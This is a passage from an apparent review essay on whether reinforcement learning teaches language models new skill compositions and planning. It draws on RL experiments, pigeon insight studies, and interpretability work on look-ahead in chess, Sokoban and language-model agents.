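where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *m* is the group's average, and *s* is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

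Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this deprives a model of feedback on the problems it can't yet solve. In their tests of five models, ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. They then ran three rounds, each time finding 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, training it on a teacher model's solutions to them, and resuming RL. This raised pass@256 to 9.8 points above the base models' score. The result mostly supports Yue and colleagues' diagnosis, because RL got past the limit only with the help of the teacher's solutions.

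Whether a procedure is "already in" a base model is partly a matter of degree. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is only about 2.5%, so the problem will usually look unsolvable. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain a solution. Experiments can therefore show that a base model would almost never produce a procedure within a realistic number of attempts, but not that the procedure was absent.

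### Nested string functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a new task to avoid problems that a model might have seen in pretraining. The task uses 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels, and that have meaningless names such as func_16.

The training had two stages. In the first, the researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code for each function and collected the model's correct solutions. They then trained the model to give the same solutions without seeing the code, so that it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, the model saw only the names of functions and had to predict the result of applying them. The researchers combined some functions during this stage and kept others for the test. In the test, the model therefore had to combine functions it had learned only individually,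 much like the networks that had to use "jump" in new SCAN commands.

For example, func_16 removes a letter that repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts brackets around every letter. To compute func_15(func_16("abb")), the model must first apply the inner function, which turns "abb" into "ab". The outer function then gives «a»«b». In the opposite order, the answer would be «a»«b»«b», because the brackets would separate the two b's and func_16 would no longer remove the second one.

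The table shows accuracy on new combinations after different kinds of second-stage training.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27–30% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on four functions from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practised with more than two.

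After training on single functions, the model usually failed to treat three-function problems as combinations. In more than half of its answers, it ignored the nesting, for example by analysing only one function, and in over a third it misread the structure. Compounding error can't explain this failure, because the model was about 90% accurate on one function and should have got about 73% of three-function problems right if its errors were independent. After RL on pairs of functions, the model never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining mistakes were about what a single function does.

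Yuan and colleagues also repeated the pass@k comparison. On problems with one or two functions, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, just as Yue and colleagues had found. On harder problems, the gap widened: with five functions, a model trained on both single functions and pairs was 4 points ahead on the first attempt and about 25 points ahead at pass@1024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed these gains because their base models could already solve most of the test problems given enough attempts, so the models had little need to learn anything new during RL.

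The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target using each of the given numbers once. For example, the player can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 − 14 + 18. A model that had learned the basic skills of both tasks, but had no RL, solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35%, with no RL on Countdown in either case. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but hadn't learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

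This transfer is surprising because a nested call specifies which functions to use and in what order, whereas a Countdown player has to find the right arrangement. The experiment doesn't show what transferred, but RL on pairs may simply have taught the model to carry a multi-step problem through to the end, which would help with both tasks. Llama may also have already known how to read nested calls, since they are common in code and it had seen a lot of code in pretraining.

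### From single steps to macros

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch so that they would know what its pretraining contained. They used an artificial language with 20 letters, whose rules allow certain letters to expand into longer strings and those strings to contract back into single letters. In pretraining, the model saw chains of random expansions and contractions, one rule at a time. In RL, the researchers gave it a long word they had made by repeatedly expanding one letter, and it had to contract the word back to that letter.

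The reward depended only on the final letter and the format of the steps, so the model could earn it even if some steps broke the rules. But the researchers knew all the rules, so they could check every step.

Suppose "ae" contracts to "c", and "bc" contracts to "a". The model can reduce "bae" one rule at a time by writing "bc" and then "a". A macro skips the middle step and goes directly from "bae" to "a". The model could also carry out two independent contractions at once. For example, if "dff" contracts to "b", it could turn "dffae" directly into "bc".

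These shortcuts mattered because answers were limited to 256 tokens. The problems had five levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a solution that used one rule at a time fit within the limit, but at the harder levels it was too long. Even with 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved only 62.5% of the easiest problems, 18.8% at the next level, 6.3% at the third, and none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After RL on only the three easier levels, the model could solve problems at the two hardest within 16 attempts.

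The length limit excluded the method the pretrained model had learned, so the zeros show only that it didn't find valid shortcuts on its own. It may still have been capable of making each contraction.

RL produced the shortcuts (macros) gradually. At first, successful solutions consisted mainly of single steps. Macros began to increase after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps from around 12,500. By the end, the model had used most of the macros in its solutions before, so it had built up a stock of new skills instead of finding a different shortcut each time.

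Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by looking at what each method does with a feature of a solution, such as a particular shortcut. Suppose *n* of the *G* attempts at a problem succeed, and the feature appears in *k*₊ of the successes and *k*₋ of the failures. GRPO makes the feature more common if

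*k*₊/*n* − *k*₋/(*G* − *n*)

is positive, and less common if it is negative. For example, if an invalid shortcut appears in one of two successes and in both of two failures, the result is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning copies both successes in full, including the invalid shortcut.

Pretraining still strongly affected whether macros appeared. RL produced few macros when contractions rarely followed one another in the pretraining data, even if the total number of contractions was the same. The model needed to have seen simple reductions in sequence before RL could compress them.

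A fixed macro such as "bae" to "a" could be just a memorised string. The researchers therefore ran a similar experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, had to simplify logical circuits within 128 tokens. Initial fine-tuning taught it to simplify one gate at a time. During RL, it learned that "A XOR (B XOR B)" is equivalent to "A", because B XOR B is always false and XOR with false changes nothing. It applied this macro correctly in all 20 test circuits where the macro was relevant, each with different variables. In 7 of 9 cases, it also correctly applied a closely related macro that RL had never required. But it never simplified "(X AND Y) OR X" to "X" in the 11 circuits where that would have worked. RL had taught the model general operations, but it applied them only to problems with a similar structure.

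### Choosing among known strategies

RL can also produce large improvements without creating a new procedure. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols stand for numbers that wrap around after 10, like hours on a clock. The model had to either apply a series of operations to a given number or find the starting number from the operations and the result.

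Suppose adding 3 to an unknown number and then doubling it gives 10. Working backwards, the model halves 10 to get 5, then subtracts 3 to get 2. Working forwards, it has to apply both operations to an unknown *x* and solve 2(*x* + 3) = 10. Forward reasoning is the easier direction only when the starting number is known.

The researchers fine-tuned separate models on examples of forward reasoning, backward reasoning, or a random mixture of both. These examples had two to five operations. They then trained each model with RL on problems with six to nine operations. The table shows each model's accuracy on these longer problems before and after RL.

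| Reasoning in the fine-tuning examples | Finding the result | Finding the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

Before RL training, the model that knew both strategies chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of training, it learned to match the strategy to the type of problem. The wording of each problem made its type clear, so the model didn't need to search for the right strategy. The models that knew only one strategy never discovered the other.

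However, RL could make a strategy the model had already learned much more reliable, as the improvement in backward reasoning shows. This worked only if the problems used in RL were harder than those used in fine-tuning. When RL used problems with two to five operations, the models that had learned a single strategy got slightly worse at longer problems.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also varied the mix of problems in RL. When 90% of the problems required finding the result, the share of forward reasoning in the model's answers rose to match. A kind of reasoning may therefore become much more common during RL because it suits the training problems, even if RL did not create it. The researchers suggest this may help explain why RL makes models backtrack more often.

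Their experiment on composition conflicts most directly with Yuan and colleagues' results. Each problem had three to five parts, and the answer to one part became an input to the next. RL greatly improved performance if the fine-tuning examples had included two-part problems, but otherwise brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts.

### Separate skills and whole tasks

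He and colleagues asked whether it is better to practise skills separately or as part of a whole task. Their graphs of tasks have three levels of complexity.

| Level | Structure | Added difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A chain that repeats one skill | Staying accurate over many steps | Inserting several items into a list |
| II | A chain of different skills | Switching between skills | Inserting and deleting items |
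| III | Branches that later merge | Combining results from different parts of the solution | Building a tree of summaries for a list of numbers |

When practicing a skill separately, the model might have to insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3] at position 2, counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In whole-task practice, it might then have to delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. For Levels I and II, the researchers used five data structures, including lists and search trees. They trained on small problems and tested on problems up to three times the size of the largest training problem.

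At Level III, the model repeatedly splits a list in half, summarises each half, and merges the summaries. Each summary includes the highest total of any unbroken run of numbers. For the list [3, −1, 4, 2], the best run in the left half totals 3 and the best in the right half totals 6, but the best run overall spans both halves and totals 8. To find it, the model also needs the best total for a run ending with the left half's last number, which is 2, and for a run starting with the right half's first number, which is 6.

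At every level, RL on separate skills improved those skills but helped little with whole tasks, while RL on whole tasks improved both. At Level II, models that had practised skills separately stayed close to the base model's accuracy, however often a task switched between inserting and deleting. The contrast was sharpest at Level III, where all the models were nearly perfect at the separate steps. After separate practice, accuracy on whole tasks soon fell to almost zero as the lists got longer. Whole-task practice helped a lot, though accuracy still dropped sharply on long lists. This fits He and colleagues' analysis of compounding error and coverage.

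They found the same pattern in a small test with software tools, where training on requests that needed one tool call didn't prepare a model well for requests that needed several. But whole-task training helped only modestly on tasks that required skills missing from the training problems, such as working in several dimensions.

### New structures and chained mathematics problems

Most of these experiments test longer combinations than the model practised, rather than new structures. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) criticises Yuan and colleagues for only lengthening a chain of functions, and uses Countdown to test greater length and new structure separately.

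After RL on puzzles with three and four numbers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts. In another experiment, Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions, and the model still learned to solve such puzzles. Before RL, it could write expressions of this form but almost never did so for the right puzzle. RL may therefore have taught it when to use a structure it already knew. The result is consistent with both strategy selection and composition, and the researchers don't try to determine which explains it.

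Some solution structures were much harder than others. One way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8/(3 − 8/3). The model has to write "8/" before the expression in brackets, so it commits to the division early. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered with a division of one number by an expression with three, it was right 61% of the time. It was right 77% of the time when the three-number expression came first, and 88% when each side had two numbers. The number of operations was the same in all three cases, so length alone can't explain the difference.

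In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied whole-task training to ordinary mathematics by linking existing problems. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of *n* that satisfy |2*n* − 7| = 3, which is 7. In the combined problem, X is this sum, Y is X − 6, and Y replaces the number 1 in a second problem. The model has to solve the first problem to get the second one right.

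With 12,000 training problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on linked pairs averaged 30.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 28.1% when trained on the original problems. Placing two problems side by side without linking them lowered the score to 24.8%. Linking the problems but supplying the first answer gave a score of 28.0%, so the model had to work out that answer itself to benefit. Training on pairs also raised accuracy on linked sets of three from 40.3% to 69.4%. But the model could already solve many of these sets after RL on ordinary problems, so this result doesn't show that RL can teach composition from scratch.

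### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the training tasks. Yuan and colleagues found almost no transfer from single functions to combinations of three, which agrees with He and colleagues' results and with the weak gains on combined problems in OMEGA. Yuan's and He's teams also found that practice on combinations works, so the claim that RL teaches composition is compatible with the finding that RL on separate skills does not.

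The choice of test problems explains much of the conflict over pass@k. If a base model can solve nearly every test problem in 1,000 attempts, RL has almost no room to increase pass@1000, whatever it teaches. In a single experiment, Yuan and colleagues found that the gap between the RL-trained and base models closed on easy problems and widened on hard ones. This doesn't make Yue and colleagues' findings wrong for the benchmarks they used. The RL-trained models fell behind the base models there, so they had lost some solutions as well as failing to gain new ones.

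The results of Krishnamurthy and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Yuan and colleagues, since both groups used RL on combinations. One likely explanation is that Yuan and colleagues' model succeeded more often at the start. They began RL with two-part problems, which their model could already solve given enough attempts, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with three to five parts. If the latter model had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving such a problem, a group of eight attempts would contain a success less than 1% of the time, and RL would have almost nothing to reinforce. Two-part examples in fine-tuning might have helped mainly by making early successes more common.

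The models may also have learned different things before RL. Llama probably knew how to read nested function calls, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues' multi-part problems had an unusual format. Abdulsalam and colleagues' pretraining experiment supports this explanation, because RL produced macros only after the model had seen simple steps in sequence. But their model had never seen the macros, so RL can produce a procedure without earlier examples of it.

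Other differences between the experiments explain less. Nearly all of them used GRPO or a close variant with rewards for correct final answers, and Yue and colleagues found little difference between six RL algorithms. Small models can also learn to compose skills, since Abdulsalam and colleagues' transformer did so at about a hundredth the size of Qwen3-4B. He and colleagues trained for only 30 steps, but longer training might not have made separate skills transfer, since Yuan and colleagues trained on single functions for hundreds of steps and still got almost no transfer to compositions of three.

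A direct test would be to repeat Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment but move the two-part problems from fine-tuning to RL. If the model then learned to solve longer problems, the original model probably failed because it lacked early successes. If it still failed, it probably needed to see examples of composition before RL could improve on them.

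## Telling recombination from planning: behavioural tests and network internals

A model's success on new problems doesn't show whether it recombined familiar skills or predicted where each step would lead. Psychologists studying animals faced this difficulty long before AI researchers did. They dealt with it by controlling what an animal had learned before a test and setting up situations in which habit and foresight would lead to different actions. AI researchers can also look inside a network and change what they find there.

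### The box-and-banana problem

In 1917, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described hanging a banana out of reach of six chimpanzees and leaving a wooden crate elsewhere in the room. They jumped for the banana but couldn't reach it. Then one paced for several minutes, suddenly moved the crate near the banana, and jumped from it to pull the banana down. Köhler saw this as insight, but little was known about what his chimpanzees had already learned about boxes.

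In *'Insight' in the pigeon* (1984), Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues gave the same problem to 11 pigeons. Pigeons don't normally push objects toward things or climb on objects to reach something, so the researchers could choose which of these skills each bird had.

The researchers taught the two skills separately. In some sessions, the bird pushed a small cardboard box toward a green spot placed at random along the base of the wall. Pushing earned nothing when the spot was missing, so the bird learned not to push then. In other sessions, the bird climbed onto a fixed box and pecked a toy banana hanging above it. The banana was never there during pushing practice, so no bird had earned food by pushing a box toward it. The researchers also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it.

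In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box was elsewhere, and there was no green spot. The first three birds behaved almost identically. Each stretched toward the banana, looked back and forth between it and the box, and then suddenly started pushing the box toward the banana. It kept looking at the banana and correcting the box's course, stopped in the right place, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana.

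The other birds' training differed in ways that show which experiences mattered.

| What the birds had learned | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing toward a spot, climbing and pecking, not jumping or flying | 4 | All solved it, though one took 24 minutes under bright filming lights |
| The same, but without learning not to jump or fly | 1 | Jumped and flew for several minutes, then solved it after about 7 |
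| Climbing and pecking, and pushing in no particular direction | 2 | Pushed the box all over the floor, and one ended up in the right place after more than 14 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking, but not pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking, but not climbing | 2 | Stretched toward a banana hung above the box, then gave up |

Epstein and colleagues offered a tentative explanation that doesn't involve foresight. At first, the banana and the box prompt competing behaviours, which makes the bird look puzzled. The bird soon stops reaching for the banana because reaching has recently gone unrewarded. It then turns to the box, in a situation close to the one in which pushing was rewarded. Once the box is under the banana, the bird sees the scene in which it learned to climb. The researchers call this "automatic chaining" because each action produces the cue for the next. It is a clear case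 of recombination, with the position of the box linking one skill to the next.

The explanation is weakest on why the birds pushed toward the banana, which the researchers admitted was unclear. In related experiments, birds that had learned to push toward the spot did not push toward the banana until they had also learned to peck it. The banana therefore had to matter to a bird before the bird would push toward it, and a defender of foresight could say that this is what it means to have a goal.

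Pigeons also managed longer combinations of learned behaviours. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires* (1985), Epstein taught climbing, pushing and pecking separately. For *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (1987), he also taught a pigeon to open a door, then put the box behind the door and the banana out of reach. The bird quickly combined all four behaviours to solve the problem.

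### Adding a useless box

If a pigeon understands why the box helps, it should ignore a box it can't stand on. Cook and Fowler (2013) tested this in *"Insight" in pigeons*, after repeating the original experiment with two birds.

One of those birds failed its first test. It pushed the box for 20 minutes and never climbed onto it, even when the box was near the banana. Cook and Fowler realised that they hadn't taught it to stop pushing when the target was missing. After six sessions of modified training, it solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box closer to the banana. The other bird had the modified training from the start and took 166 seconds. The birds evidently had to learn when to stop pushing as well as how to push.

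Both birds then succeeded with a red box that they had practised standing on but never pushing. They took much longer, about eight and ten minutes, but they had extended pushing to a new object as well as combining it with standing on the box.

For the main test, Cook and Fowler made two blue boxes of the same size. One had a flat top, while the other had an upturned funnel and metal knobs that kept birds from standing on it. The birds learned to push both boxes to a dot equally well. Cook and Fowler then gave them both boxes with the banana out of reach.

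One bird from the first experiment pushed both boxes around and never reached the banana in two tests of about ten minutes each. A new bird reached it in all three tests, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds, but it also moved the useless box each time. In its second test, it moved the useless box 302 cm and the useful one 183 cm. When only the useful box was present, this bird pushed it almost straight to the banana and finished in 24 seconds. A third bird never succeeded, but it hardly touched the boxes.

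This is what chaining predicts, because pushing either box had earned the same reward. But the evidence comes from very few birds, and they had never practised standing on the blue boxes, only on boxes of other colours. An animal that could plan but had not worked out what the funnel meant would also have pushed the wrong box. So the result is better evidence that the pigeons didn't judge a box by its shape than that they couldn't plan with facts they already knew. Cook and Fowler themselves think practice at standing on the useful box might have helped.

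### Outcome devaluation

The standard test of whether an animal's action is goal-directed avoids some of these problems by changing the value of a familiar result. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets less attractive without involving the lever, for example by letting the rat eat its fill of them or making it ill after it eats them. Finally, the rat can press the lever again, but pressing no longer delivers pellets, so it can't learn anything new about what pressing leads to.

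If the rat now presses less than a rat that still likes the pellets, its pressing must depend on what it expects to get and how much it wants that outcome. If it presses just as much, the lever is triggering a habit. The same animal can show both patterns, because an action that starts as goal-directed may become habitual with long practice.

Passing this test requires much less than search over world states. The rat needs a link from pressing to pellets and another from pellets to their current value, but it doesn't have to compare several actions or look more than one step ahead. The test can therefore show that an action isn't a pure habit, but not that the animal plans.

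The test is hard to apply directly to a language model. A researcher can tell the model that a result no longer matters, but following that instruction may itself be a learned skill. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test by making a familiar object useless. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to move through a grid to a goal square one step at a time. It could see the whole grid as text.

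In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that didn't follow a shortest route, 75% went toward the key. In a third version, two routes were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical grid with no key.

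The drop from 100% to 17% shows that the model's behaviour depended heavily on whether the key was useful. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the remaining attraction to the key comes from training text, where keys usually mean progress in a game. However, removing the door also changed what the model could see, so a simple rule such as "fetch the key if there is a door" would produce nearly the same results. Real devaluation tests avoid this problem by leaving the scene unchanged.

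### Measuring how fully a model uses its skills

A model may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from effort by defining goal-directedness as a tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

(*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

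where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result it would get by making full use of its skills. A score of 1 means that it used them fully, even if they were poor.

One task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. To estimate *R*\*, the researchers first test how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block when that is its only task. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose random choices give an average tower of 15 cm, the simulated builder reaches 18 cm, and the model reaches 17 cm. The model's score is then 2/3.

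The other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers despite random disruptions, and to do all this while measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from early 2025 or before. Most did not make full use of their skills, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. Urging one of the models to "really go for it" helped only a little.

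The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the score seems to capture something stable. But it doesn't distinguish habit from planning, because a model could get a perfect score by applying well-learned routines. A low score is also ambiguous, because it could reflect either a lack of motivation or trouble combining skills, as in He and colleagues' experiments. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume the models correctly identify how the parts of a task fit together. The models' written reasoning suggests that they nearly always did, although some tasks needed an extra hint.

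### Narrow rules inside networks

Behaviour alone leaves these questions open, so researchers also study the activity inside networks. Probes can find information in this activity, such as a future move. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers change the activity and measure the effect on the output. These interventions can still mislead because, as *Searching for Search* points out, features depend on one another, so it is hard to change one without disturbing the rest.

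*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) cites work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. For example, when a network adds 47 and 28, one rule might favour answers in the seventies because of the rough size of the numbers, while another favours answers ending in 5 because the last digits are 7 and 8. Only 75 satisfies both, so the two rules together produce the correct answer without carrying a digit.

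Networks can learn more than narrow rules, though. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict moves in the board game Othello and found that it had learned to represent the board. Changing this representation changed the network's predictions. But a network could use a representation of the current board just to apply simple rules about which moves are legal, so evidence of planning has to involve the future.

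### Look-ahead in a chess network

The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, with the tree search removed. The network is a 15-layer transformer that processes a position once and outputs a move. It has separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change the activity for one square at a time.

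The study used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, and then gives checkmate with a rook on the third move (counting Black's capture as the second). If the network looks ahead, its activity on the square where the rook will land should affect its decision to move the knight.

To test this, the researchers changed one detail of each position, such as adding or removing a piece, and ran the network on the altered board. They then copied the activity for one square from that run into a run on the original board. At layer 10, copying the activity for the third move's square reduced the network's preference for the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Copying the activity for the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the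 first move's square and the altered one, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. They set to zero the one number, out of about 1.5 million, that controls this connection. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this hurt the network's odds of choosing the correct move at least as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 18% would. A probe predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

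This is strong evidence that future moves influence the network's choice. But Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives, as a search would. They also chose puzzles that are hard to solve by rules of thumb, and the network may rarely look ahead in ordinary positions.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though these were faint. He also studied 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines. Disrupting the square for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it was evaluating both.

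However, the mechanisms depended heavily on the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, and mattered more when checkmate was near. It also responded to similar patterns of moves whether they came sooner or later. Cruz concludes that his methods can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The two may not be fully distinct, since a network could look ahead by applying learned patterns to positions that haven't arisen yet.

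### When habit overrules look-ahead

A network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer but not at the final one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, including some in which the network could force checkmate on its next turn.

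The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that the network solved. Cutting the connection in layer 12 still reduced the network's preference for the correct move. The network has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

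The network's style of play changed between its middle layers, which favoured threats against the opponent, and its late layers, which increasingly favoured safety. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved giving up material, but the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore shifted the activity in a late layer to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 new successes and 129 new failures.

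Playing safe is sensible in most positions, and the network seems to have also played safe in the rare positions where doing so is a mistake. This complicates the dispute over whether capable networks will contain general search or a bundle of heuristics, because this network has both, and the heuristics sometimes decide the move. Someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have wrongly predicted the network's behaviour in those positions.

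### Strong chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues, in *Grandmaster-level chess without search* (2024), trained a transformer that plays very strong chess with no search program running alongside it. The network learned from evaluations by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that searches many moves ahead, so much of the foresight behind its play was already in the training data.

On its own, Leela's network is rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess and is at least as strong as the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained. But it too learned from search, in this case tree searches by an earlier version of Leela, which identified moves that still looked good after their consequences were explored in depth.

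A network that plays without a search program may still search internally. Jenner and colleagues point out that the two networks are similar in design and strength, so the one that learned from Stockfish may also have learned to look ahead.

These networks show that training can turn the results of search into fast responses that work in new positions. This fits the account by Hubinger and colleagues, in which training can find good actions in advance. But this evidence doesn't show that a system could reach this level without a search program to learn from. Programs can search chess well and produce as many labelled positions as anyone wants, while most tasks outside games have no equivalent of Stockfish.

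### Plans in a puzzle-solving agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent learned to plan without copying a searcher. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the agent, which had learned the game by reinforcement learning and was given no search procedure or model for predicting the results of its moves.

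They tested whether the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes on the agent's internal activity to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted where the agent itself would move. Both kinds were far more accurate than similar probes given only the board, so the agent's activity contained information about its future moves that is hard to extract from the position.

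When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths developed as the agent processed a position. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often at the same time, which the researchers compare to a search that works from both ends at once. In one case, the agent began with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could also steer the agent by changing its internal plans.

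*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) points out that Bush and colleagues tested their interventions on simple levels, most of which don't require long-term planning. On hard levels, changing the agent's actions required a more precise way of editing the network's activity. The evidence that plans control behaviour is therefore less straightforward on the levels where planning matters most.

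The agent's design may help explain why it learned to plan. It runs the same layers three times before each move, so it can reuse them to improve a plan. Vendrov thought the recursive structure of search would be useful in this kind of network. Agents of this type also solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute before acting, and they began to benefit from that time at about the same point in training as the internal plans appeared. Extra time would help an agent less if it relied on a fixed set of reactions.

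Even so, the agent plans only for Sokoban. It works toward different targets and can change which box goes to which target, but these experiments don't show that it could plan for an unrelated goal, the way Wentworth's general-purpose search would.

### Plans in language models

There is also evidence that language models plan over shorter distances. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic report that before Claude 3.5 Haiku starts the second line of a rhyming couplet, it already represents a word that could end the line. When they replaced this word inside the network, the model often wrote a different line that led naturally to the new word. This is hard to explain if the model picks each word in turn and looks for a rhyme only at the end. But the plan covers a single line, and the model may have learned this way of writing verse as a skill in its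 own right.

Arghal and colleagues looked for longer plans in GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through their grids. They first used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, the best probe identified about three-quarters of the squares correctly. The map showed the agent and the goal in roughly the right places but left out many walls. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map.

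Other probes predicted the next ten moves at once. They got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5% using activity from afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best result for getting all of the first five moves right was only 7.3%, using activity from before the reasoning. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but that comparison overstates how well the probe did, because a route across an open grid often repeats the same direction.

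The interventions also gave much weaker results than those in chess. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of move only when they did it at every layer at once, either in the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer had no effect at the positions where the probes had read the map and the plan, so the model may not have been using that information there to choose its moves.

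## Agents, robots and harnesses that reuse trained skills

Researchers need probes and interventions when nobody knows how a network chooses its actions. Some systems are easier to analyse because their designers built in a way of combining learned skills. Researchers can then identify which component combines the skills and where its knowledge of how to combine them comes from. In the simplest case, the component is a formula that programmers wrote.

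### Re-scoring old policies for a new goal

In reinforcement learning, an ordinary agent learns one score for each action, which estimates the total reward that will follow. If the reward changes, the scores are wrong and the agent has to learn new ones. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that avoids this relearning by storing the components of each score separately.

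Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the amounts of coffee and food that an agent collects. For each policy, the agent learns how much of each feature to expect in total if it takes a certain action now and follows the policy from then on, with later amounts counting for less. These expected totals are the policy's successor features. The score of action *a* in situation *s* under policy *i* is

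*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) = *ψ*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) · *w*,

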